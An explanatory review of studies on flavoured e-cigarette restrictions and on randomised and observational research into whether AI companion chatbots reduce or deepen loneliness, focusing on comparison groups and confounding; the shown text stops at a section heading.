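*Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) compared states that restricted flavoured e-cigarettes with states that didn't, using survey data from 2016 to 2023 on 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. Its main estimates come from the 31 states that had asked about vaping consistently. The restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points. Daily smoking was falling in general, so the increase means that smoking fell less than expected.

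Dividing 2.2 by 3.6 gives 0.61 extra daily smokers for each daily vaper lost. If the extra smokers are people who would otherwise have vaped, 0.61 is an estimate of *s*, and the restrictions increased total harm unless vaping is more than 61% as harmful as smoking. In a survey of experts that Friedman and colleagues cite, the average guess at vaping's relative harm was 37% and the median 25%. However, both effects are uncertain, and the ends of their confidence intervals allow a ratio as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.6. If either of the experts' figures is right, a ratio of 0.2 would mean the restrictions reduced harm. The ratio also applies only to people who stopped vaping, or never started, because of the restrictions. Those who carried on with unflavoured vapes might have a different *s*.

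### How much depends on the comparison states

*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the first six states that had permanent flavour restrictions with other states. Among people aged 18 to 24, it found smoking was 3.7 percentage points higher than expected in 2021, 2.7 points higher in 2022 and 3.2 points higher in 2023. Vaping was 6.7 points lower than expected in 2022.

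The estimate depends heavily on how far smoking would have been expected to fall without the restrictions. In the states with restrictions, smoking in this age group fell from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023. In the others, it fell from 12.1% to 6.3%, a drop of 5.8 points. If the first group had also fallen by 5.8 points, only 0.9% would have smoked in 2023, which seems implausibly low. If it had fallen by the same *proportion* as the others, it would have reached about 3.5%, and the restrictions would account for only 0.3 points of additional smoking. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking in these states may have been approaching a floor.

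Other results make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Friedman and colleagues got similar estimates after dropping the ten states with the most smokers. Cheng and colleagues found that the extra smoking was mostly among current and former vapers, as one would expect if people had switched. Cigarette sales also seem to have gone up. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, used US retail data from January 2018 to March 2023 and estimated that people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every 0.7 ml pod of e-cigarette liquid that went unsold because of a restriction. Some of the increase came from brands disproportionately popular with underage smokers, but sales data don't identify the buyers.

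Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, found the same pattern in Canada, where provincial restrictions increased cigarette sales by 9.6%. A low starting point is less of a problem here because they measured proportional changes. However, their cigarette figures are shipments to wholesalers and retailers, which vary widely from month to month, and only five provinces in the cigarette analysis had restrictions.

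### Taxes and age limits

Taxes make vaping more expensive but leave the products on sale, and states have introduced them at different times. In a study that Begh and colleagues review, Abouk and colleagues (2023) estimated that a $1 increase in e-cigarette tax raised teenage smoking by 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.6. A second survey gave an estimate of 0.7 points, which was too imprecise to be very useful. Among people aged 18 to 25, Friedman and Pesko (2022) put the increase at 3.7 points. A $1 rise is large, since the average tax in Friedman's 31 states was about 50 cents per millilitre in 2023. Pesko and Warman (2021) looked at prices instead and found no significant effect on whether teenagers smoked.

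Studies disagree about whether laws against selling e-cigarettes to minors increase or reduce smoking. Friedman (2015) found that the laws raised smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by 0.9 percentage points, while Abouk and Adams (2017) found that they reduced it by 2.0 points among students in their last year of high school. Begh and colleagues considered the second study much more prone to bias.

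Begh's review includes 21 studies of how youth smoking changed as e-cigarettes became easier or harder to get. In 15 of them, smoking was lower where e-cigarettes were easier to get, and 12 of these results were statistically significant. The studies with the least risk of bias were the most likely to show this. The typical effect was one or two percentage points. Begh and colleagues still rate the evidence as very uncertain, partly because the researchers had not registered their analyses in advance. The 12 significant results are also not fully independent, because Friedman or her frequent co-author Michael Pesko worked on nine of the studies behind them.

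### Results that don't fit

The evidence for substitution is weaker for schoolchildren than for young adults. Cheng and colleagues found that smoking among high-school students was 1.8 points higher than expected in 2021, but by 2023 the difference was only 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. The 2021 school survey also took place in autumn rather than spring because of the pandemic. Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive E-Cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use Among Youth and Adults*, also found signs of more smoking among teenagers, but smoking trends in the two groups of states already differed before the bans, so the comparison is unreliable.

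It isn't clear that the bans kept many teenagers from vaping. Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults*, followed people who had never vaped. Before the bans, 10.9% of 18- to 24-year-olds started vaping. The bans reduced that share by about six percentage points but had no detectable effect on those aged 12 to 17. Lin and colleagues measured only vaping, so their results don't show whether the young adults who didn't start vaping smoked instead.

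The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. Most of the state restrictions took effect in early or mid-2020, along with the pandemic, which could have affected smoking differently in different states. In Cheng's results for young adults, smoking was clearly higher than expected in 2021, a year before the drop in vaping became statistically significant. If people smoked more because they could no longer vape, vaping should have fallen first or at the same time. It may well have, since the 2021 estimate was a drop of 4.4 points, though with a wide margin of error.

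Researchers also disagree about Maryland, whose restriction exempted menthol and refillable devices. Friedman and colleagues found that both vaping and smoking fell there among 18- to 29-year-olds, and suggested that a narrower rule might not push people towards cigarettes. Cheng and colleagues found more smoking than expected among Maryland's high-school students and 18- to 24-year-olds.

Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes as well as flavoured vapes. *Impact of state cigarette and e-cigarette flavors bans on smoking, vaping and dual use in the United States* (2025) reports that 9% of people who both smoked and vaped quit both products in Massachusetts, compared with 3% in states without bans. Most changed nothing in either case. How people respond to losing flavoured vapes may therefore depend on which cigarettes they can still buy. But Canada has also banned menthol cigarettes, and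 cigarette sales still rose there.

### Who paid for the research

Several papers that defend common liability or substitution have links to the industry or to groups that campaign for vaping. Lee's paper has at least one author who worked in Philip Morris's research division. Phillips worked for a consumer association that promotes smoke-free alternatives to cigarettes, and Selya works for Pinney Associates, a private consultancy. Cotti's flavour-ban study has two authors who had a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which received money from a Philip Morris company until 2023. Cotti and colleagues state that the organisation had no role in the analysis.

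A company that sells vapes benefits if regulators believe that vaping replaces smoking. It can influence research without anyone faking data, for example by funding studies that are likely to produce favorable results or by not publishing unfavorable ones. Industry funding is a good reason to check whether the researchers planned their analysis in advance and whether anyone without the same funding has found the same thing, but it doesn't show that a result is wrong.

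Anyone can check Lee's result for an invented population by redoing the arithmetic. Cotti and colleagues found that flavour bans increased smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points. In the same month, Saffer and colleagues also reported that young adults vaped less and smoked more. Neither team knew about the other's paper until it had finished its own. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a US government agency, funded Saffer's study and, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study reveals mixed impact of state e-cigarette flavor bans*, Cheng's. It also supports Pesko's research, including the Canadian study. The main evidence for substitution therefore doesn't depend on industry money.

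A commentary like Selya's is harder to check because its conclusion depends heavily on which studies she picks and how she reads them. She concludes that common liability is the better explanation. Begh and colleagues, none of whom declares tobacco or e-cigarette industry funding, reviewed much of the same evidence and concluded only that it is unclear whether vaping causes smoking.

### What vapers would otherwise have done

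In Great Britain, 6.4% of 11- to 17-year-olds vaped in 2026, down from a peak of 7.6% in 2023, according to *Young people's perspectives on vape access and policy*. The UK government banned disposable vapes in June 2025 and introduced a duty on vaping products in October 2026. Both changes apply to the whole country, so researchers can't compare one British region with another to measure the effects, as they did with American states.

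The cohort studies in Begh's review cover roughly half a million young people, but they can't establish how many vapers would otherwise have smoked. More participants would make the odds ratios more precise, but those who vaped would still differ from those who didn't. Studies that follow AI companion users for months have the same problem. Changes in what people can buy provide better evidence because they affect people who didn't choose them. Evidence from flavour restrictions suggests that a substantial share of the young American adults they kept from vaping smoked instead.

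## Experiments that compare an AI companion with a person, a diary or nothing

Several teams have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot. Researchers can't ethically do the same with e-cigarettes and teenagers who have never smoked, so there they have had to rely on the effects of bans and taxes. Random assignment deals with confounding, but researchers still have to choose what the comparison group does. Depending on that choice, the same chatbot can appear to relieve loneliness well or not at all.

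### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared talking to a chatbot with three other ways of spending 15 minutes. The participants came from a website for small paid tasks. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, some chatted by text with another participant, some watched whatever they liked on YouTube, and some sat alone without any device, person or pet. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterwards.

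Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot Jessie, 7.1 points among those who talked to a person and 3.1 points among those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing and by 3.7 points compared with watching YouTube. Talking to the chatbot and talking to a person reduced it by practically the same amount.

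We can put these figures into the formula for the net effect. Suppose that half of Jessie's users would otherwise have watched YouTube, a quarter would have talked to someone and a quarter would have done nothing. Without the chatbot, their loneliness would have fallen by 2.1 points on average, so the chatbot's net effect is a reduction of 4.7 points. If all of them would otherwise have talked to someone, the net effect is about zero.

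The estimates are rough, because each group had only 37 to 58 people after exclusions. The confidence interval for the chatbot's advantage over YouTube, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −1 to 8 points, so the advantage could be due to chance. Compared with a person, the chatbot could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 6 points better. Its advantage over doing nothing is clear, but partly because doing nothing made people lonelier. Doing nothing is also an unusual alternative, since few people spend a lonely evening without even a phone. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, social media and YouTube were the most popular answers, and nobody mentioned an AI companion.

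### A week of conversations

De Freitas and colleagues then ran a longer experiment with a newer model that remembered earlier conversations. For a week, 314 people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. The chatbot users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. Their scores after talking were about 5 points lower than the control group's, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

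The benefit doesn't seem to have built up. Loneliness declined by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot users and 1.4 points a day in the control group. If each conversation had made people a little less lonely permanently, the chatbot users should have improved faster. Their average score before a conversation was also no better than the control group's scores of 33 to 37 on the days that De Freitas and colleagues report, so most of the relief had probably gone by the next day. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

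Oddly, people in the control group became less lonely just by filling in a questionnaire. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. De Freitas wrote in To Vima that companion users' loneliness fell by an average of 16 points, but the control group's fell by 1.4 points a day, or about 8.5 points over the same week, without any chatbot.

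*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. The same caution applies here, because without a control group nobody can tell how much of such a decline would have happened anyway.

Distress after a breakup tends to fade with time. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup* (2026), 85% of the people who had one session with a chatbot were less distressed a week later, but so were 69% of those who had only filled in questionnaires. The chatbot group improved more, by 9.2 points against 3.7, a difference of 0.70 SD, which is large for a single session. However, about a third of the participants had dropped out by then, and we can't tell from this result whether an hour with a friend would have helped as much.

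### Two weeks of texting

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student in psychology there, and four colleagues. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks. One group texted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another group texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

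At the end, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely than before. Those who had talked to Sam were about as lonely as those who had kept the diary, though they reported less negative mood after a chat than the diary group did after writing. Li and colleagues had registered the study in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a convenient result afterwards (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*).

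Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of the students who texted a person swapped contact details at the end (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Each pair had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have given the human partners an advantage over Sam.

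### Word games and ordinary life

A one-sentence diary takes almost no time, so it doesn't replace the minutes someone would spend with a chatbot. Word games come closer to what people do on their phones anyway. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

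*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a follow-up four weeks later, which found that the word games were also more habit-forming than the chatbot. Critics who worry that companions are addictive should therefore compare them with whatever else is on the phone. But the participants had been told to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so the result may not apply to someone who sought out a companion and talks to it for hours.

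Neither this trial, with 183 people, nor Li's was large enough to rule out small effects. With about 100 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more. If a companion made its users lonelier by 0.1 SD, the effect would probably not have shown up in either trial.

A French trial, which had 12,365 participants according to Osmonbekov, was large enough to detect much smaller effects. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. They still rated the conversations as pleasant.

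A big advantage of a control group that carries on as usual is that researchers don't have to guess at diversion shares, because its members do whatever they would have done anyway. Some will have called a friend and some will have watched television. But people who seek out an AI companion may have fewer friends to call, so their diversion shares may differ from those of French adults in general.

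The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), specifies that the control group should continue its usual AI use. The trial therefore measures the effect of additional personal conversations, not of having AI at all. Loneliness also fell when Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, though most of them used AI mainly for productivity.

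It isn't clear why the French participants felt worse. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, thinking about personal problems every day might be harmful with or without a chatbot. A group that wrote about their problems for the same length of time would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

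### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

Many trials of mental health apps put the control group on a *waiting list*, so its members get the app after the trial ends. This is cheap and seems fair to everyone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* to test Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with students about their feelings and suggests activities such as complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 American students to get the app straight away or to wait, and followed them for six weeks.

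Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among students with the app. The standardised effect was tiny (−0.03 for each two-week step), and the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. De Freitas, who also worked on this study, advises the company and owns shares in it.

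Psychotherapy trials provide good evidence that using a waiting list as the control group exaggerates benefits. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 333 trials. Therapy seemed to reduce depression by 0.95 SD in trials with a waiting list, but only by 0.63 SD in trials where the control group got its usual care. The patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 SD and people in usual care by 0.64 SD. That gap of 0.27 SD accounts for most of the difference between the two results.

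People in usual care may improve more than people on a waiting list because some get other help. But waiting might also hold people back, if they put off acting on their problem until the treatment arrives. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this by sending the same personalised feedback to 185 problem drinkers. They told half that this was the treatment and the other half that the treatment would come in four weeks.

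A month later, 28% of those who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, compared with 14% of those who thought they were waiting. But the researchers hadn't planned to look at this outcome, and they found no overall difference on the three outcomes they had planned to look at. The clearest sign of harm was among people who were already trying to cut down: those who thought they were waiting had about six more drinks a week than those who thought they had been treated.

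Students in the Flourish trial took part for course credit, and most were presumably not waiting for help with a serious problem, so they had less reason to hold off. But their expectations could still have influenced their answers, because the researchers told students in the app group that they would be using a "science-based well-being app" and then asked them to rate their own well-being. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the effect, but the effect is so small that expectations could account for all of it.

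A waiting list is sometimes the right comparator, although most companion users aren't on one. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that long waits are normal in Britain's National Health Service, so a waiting list can be a realistic control there. Someone who talks to a chatbot during a six-month wait for a therapist would otherwise wait without one.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

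Some of the longest trials have no group without a chatbot. In Fang's ChatGPT study, the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. According to Moen's (2026) summary in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, these assignments made no significant difference to the outcomes. Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied companion-like behaviour over longer exposure, but they too compared versions of a chatbot with each other.

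The formula for the net effect shows why these trials can't tell us whether people would be better off without a chatbot. When researchers subtract one version's net effect from another's, the alternatives cancel out:

**net effect of A − net effect of B = outcome with A − outcome with B**

If two versions of a chatbot do equally well, they could both be helping, both be doing harm or both be having no effect. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people's moods improved by similar amounts during conversations with two stress-management chatbots, only one of which used data from a wearable device. The researchers suggest that the guided reflection in both may have helped, but a few quiet minutes might have helped as much.

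Comparing versions of a chatbot is still the right method for design decisions. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to a caring companion, an assistant that gave no emotional responses, or a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the most limited chatbot. A caring manner therefore seems to reduce loneliness, at least immediately after the conversation. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than how competent people found the chatbot.

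Researchers can answer both questions by adding another group. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. They could therefore compare the chatbots with each other and each of them with no assigned chatbot.

The table sets out what the trials found about loneliness, starting with the comparators that demand least of people:

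| Comparator | Trial | Duration | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone without a device | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | 11.7 points lower (out of 100) |
| Answering daily questions | De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | about 5 points lower just after a conversation |
| Waiting for the app | Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | very slightly lower |
| Carrying on as usual | Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | higher |
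| One-sentence diary | Li | 2 weeks | no clear difference |
| YouTube | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | 3.7 points lower, possibly by chance |
| Word games | *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | no significant difference |
| Chatting with a stranger | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | about the same |
| Texting a fellow student | Li | 2 weeks | higher, because only the texters improved |
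| Other versions of ChatGPT | Fang's trial | 4 weeks | no significant difference between versions |

### Why De Freitas and Li seem to disagree

De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as good as a person at reducing loneliness, and Li found that it was no better than a diary. Most of this disagreement comes from when they measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a conversation, while Li compared loneliness before the study with loneliness on day 15. A chatbot could cheer someone up for an hour each evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. Both studies contain evidence of this, since Li's students were in a better mood after talking to Sam, and De Freitas's chatbot users didn't improve faster than the control group over the week.

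The human partners were also very different. In the 15-minute experiment, the other person was an anonymous stranger whom the participant would never talk to again. Li's students had two weeks to get to know someone at their own university, which would probably reduce loneliness more.

The participants differed too. De Freitas's were online workers with an average age of about 40, while Li's were new students, most of whom weren't very lonely to begin with. The students still had room to improve, since those who texted a person did. But students are surrounded by potential friends, so the results may not apply to people who are more isolated. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, makes this point and suggests that companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that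 Chinese students with severe loneliness improved more over five months if they used Replika than if they relied on standard psychological support. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that very lonely people have more to gain.

Differences between the chatbots probably matter less. Both teams built their chatbots to be warm and supportive, and Sam was more empathetic than the human partners who outperformed it. A chatbot with a better memory might do better over two weeks, but the benefits of De Freitas's chatbot didn't accumulate in the one-week experiment, even though it had a memory.

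The French result is harder to reconcile with Li's, because Fréget and colleagues found that loneliness rose, whereas Li found no change relative to the diary. The effect may be real but too small for Li's trial to detect. Alternatively, writing about one's day and talking to a chatbot about it may do the same harm, for example by making people dwell on their problems. Comparing the two would not detect that shared harm, but comparing the chatbot with ordinary life would.

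### Who would have been there to talk to?

One objection to Li's trial is that lonely students are seldom given a willing partner. For a student with nobody to text, the alternative to an AI companion is more like the diary or an evening on YouTube.

De Freitas's experiment has a less obvious version of the same problem. When the researchers couldn't find someone a human partner within a minute, they moved that person to a chatbot posing as a human. The result for human conversation therefore includes only people who got a human partner. In real life, people are lonely in large part because they have trouble finding someone to talk to.

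But a university could provide the partner, as Li and colleagues did when they paired students who had never met and asked them to send each other at least one meaningful message a day. A university deciding whether to spend money on a companion app should compare it with a texting scheme, even if no such scheme exists yet. Each pairing also helps two lonely people at once.

How reliable the scheme would have to be depends on whether loneliness is measured right after a conversation or after two weeks. In De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, talking to a person reduced loneliness by 12.0 points relative to doing nothing, and talking to the chatbot reduced it by 11.7. If students without a partner did nothing, the scheme would have to find a partner at least 97% of the time to match the chatbot, which would be difficult at two in the morning. After two weeks in Li's trial, the chatbot had reduced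 loneliness no more than a diary had, so even a scheme that worked for half of the students would probably do more good.

Pairing students with someone to write to might still work less well outside a study. Li's participants had agreed to take part, and researchers checked in with them every day. In an ordinary scheme, some students would never reply, and a few might harass their partners. The students who most need company might be the least likely to sign up. A fair trial would randomly offer students either the scheme or the app and include everyone in the results, even those whose partner stopped writing after the first day.

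## Studies that follow companion users for months

Few randomised trials of companions last longer than six weeks, but half of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed had been on the platform for more than a year. To study longer use, researchers have to observe people who chose to use a companion, which reintroduces confounding. They also need a comparison group, which often consists of other chatbot users rather than people who don't use a chatbot.

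### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, two of Li's co-authors on the texting experiment, followed adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys over 12 months, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these users may not have thought of the chatbot as a companion.

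*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use, even slightly, also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still later used chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant change in connection. The single question may capture a few bad months that the broader measure misses, or it may be noisier. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

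The alternative in this study is using chatbots less and otherwise living as usual, which is close to the comparison in the French trial. The link from use to isolation is causal only if nothing else both increased people's chatbot use and made them lonelier afterwards. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups, moves and becoming a parent, but people also become lonely gradually, without any event to report.

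### How each can predict the other

It may seem odd that loneliness predicts chatbot use and chatbot use predicts loneliness. Researchers can find both because they estimate two separate relationships, which in simplified form are:

**later loneliness = a × loneliness now + b × use now**

**later use = c × use now + d × loneliness now**

*a* and *c* reflect how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist over time. If *b* is positive, among people who start out equally lonely, those who use chatbots more end up lonelier. If *d* is positive, among people who start out using chatbots equally, the lonelier ones go on to use them more.

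Loneliness can increase chatbot use while chatbot use also increases loneliness, for example if lonely people turn to a chatbot that then keeps them at home. This feedback could be weak. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness adds 0.2 points of use, and each extra point of use adds 0.1 points of loneliness. One extra point of loneliness would then lead, through use, to only 0.02 more points of loneliness after eight months.

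A positive *b* could appear even if the chatbot had no effect. For example, a woman's closest friend might start to withdraw in January. By May she is somewhat lonely and has begun talking to a chatbot. By September the friendship is over and she is very lonely. Her chatbot use came before most of her loneliness but didn't cause it. Comparing her with someone who was equally lonely in May would still make the chatbot look harmful if that person's friendships were stable.

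Neither number is the net effect. *d* only reflects who uses chatbots. Even if *b* were entirely causal, it would measure the effect of using a chatbot more rather than less. Someone might benefit from having a companion for bad nights and still be worse off if she talked to it every night. Surveys four months apart would also miss relief that lasts only an evening.

### Lonely for the same reason

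The dispute over whether vaping is a gateway to smoking raised the same difficulty. Shyness or poor health, for example, may lead lonely people to take up companions and also keep them lonely, much as a common liability could lead a teenager to both vape and smoke. The problem may be worse for companion studies because many users are already lonely when they start, whereas vaping researchers could begin with teenagers who had never smoked.

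Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, found some evidence for shared causes when they surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. Neuroticism and a small social network could well make someone lonely with or without a chatbot.

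Problematic use is harder to interpret. If companions make people lonely by encouraging compulsive use, holding problematic use constant hides some of the harm. Researchers studying whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke run the same risk when they adjust for openness to cigarettes.

The survey also included only users, so it compared heavier use with lighter use. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that only 15% of participants logged on every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. The lack of a direct link is therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for several hours a day. Even among the participants, concluding that the amount of use has no effect requires assuming that heavier and lighter users were otherwise equally prone to loneliness.

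### Companionship or entertainment

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and compared people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship with people who used them mainly for entertainment, productivity or curiosity. On a seven-point scale, well-being was about half a point lower in the companionship group after adjusting for how intensively people used the platform, and 0.22 points lower in a model that included social network size instead.

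The comparison group uses the same chatbot for something else, such as acting out an adventure story, so even a causal result would not show that companionship users would be better off without the chatbot. The result could be causal only if the two groups had similar well-being before they started. A single survey can't show whether they did, and it seems unlikely, because people often want company when they feel low.

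More intensive use in general was associated with *higher* well-being. However, the intensity scale covers whether people are proud to tell others they use the chatbots, as well as how long they spend on them, so it may partly measure how happy they are with the product. Among the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, intensive use was not associated with higher well-being.

Zhang and colleagues found especially low well-being among companionship users who were more willing to confide in their chatbots. Confiding in a chatbot may do harm, but people also tend to confide when something is wrong, and emotional distress came up in 61% of the conversations the researchers classed as highly disclosing. The pattern was not statistically significant when they identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main purpose.

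### Character.AI users after a year

In *Living with AI Companions*, much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and got a second response from 439 of them about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues found an indirect association between chatbot use in the first survey and well-being in the second. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive users in the second survey had lower well-being at that point. Through this association, someone whose initial use was one SD above average would score about 0.03 SD lower on well-being than someone with average use, a very small difference. Initial use did not directly predict later well-being after adjustment for earlier well-being and later use.

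The link between later use and later well-being could run in either direction. To test how much the timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced later use with simulated values for use between the two surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as these values got closer to people's initial use. We would expect this if people turn to chatbots while they feel bad, but it could also happen if chatbots do harm that fades quickly.

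The study also tested whether companions displace human contact. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17 in standardised units), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of roughly −0.025. The association that remained after accounting for contact was −0.06. By these estimates, contact accounts for only about 30% of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although the paper's abstract concludes that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" it. The remaining association narrowly missed statistical significance, but that doesn't show it is zero.

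Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Their question included time with coworkers and classmates. Someone who lost a job during the year would probably see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for a chatbot, even if the chatbot hadn't replaced any time with people.

The study compares heavy users with people who used the chatbots less, including those who had quit. Those who quit are the study's closest match to people without a companion, but some may have quit because they made friends or felt better. Displacement can be the explanation only if the heavy users would have spent more time with people had they used the chatbots less.

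Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. People with higher well-being were less likely to come back, as were the most intensive users. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't account for every difference. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of the drop may reflect who came back, since the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only those who returned.

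### Reddit users before and after Replika

Another way to estimate how companion users would have fared without a companion is to compare them with similar people who didn't take one up. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on a study that did this using Reddit posts. Talayeh Aledavood and colleagues identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and examined their posts for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum.

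The researchers then used each Reddit user's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress to estimate how likely that person was to use Replika. They compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups, each representing a different alternative. One group had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa. The third had posted about films or cute animals but not about AI, and is the closest to ordinary life without a companion.

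Software classified the posts by whether they expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Among Replika users, posts expressing loneliness increased by 63% and posts expressing suicidal thoughts by 38%, relative to the group without AI. Relative to users of other chatbots, the increases were 91% and 52%. These percentages are large partly because such posts are uncommon. In the regressions, posts expressing loneliness increased by only about half a percentage point.

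The average changes suggest that Replika users expressed loneliness about as often as before, while the comparison groups expressed it less. The Replika users may have missed out on an improvement they would otherwise have had. But matching can also produce this pattern. A film forum member who seems as lonely as a typical Replika user may just be having an unusually bad year, and will probably post less about loneliness the next year. The Replika user may have been lonely for much longer.

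Someone's first post is also a poor guide to when they started using Replika. Some people may have used it for months before joining a forum, and others may have joined because something had gone wrong. A forum about companions is also a natural place to write about loneliness. As in the studies of flavour bans, the result is causal only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it. According to HIIT, the researchers say their findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

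### People with few contacts

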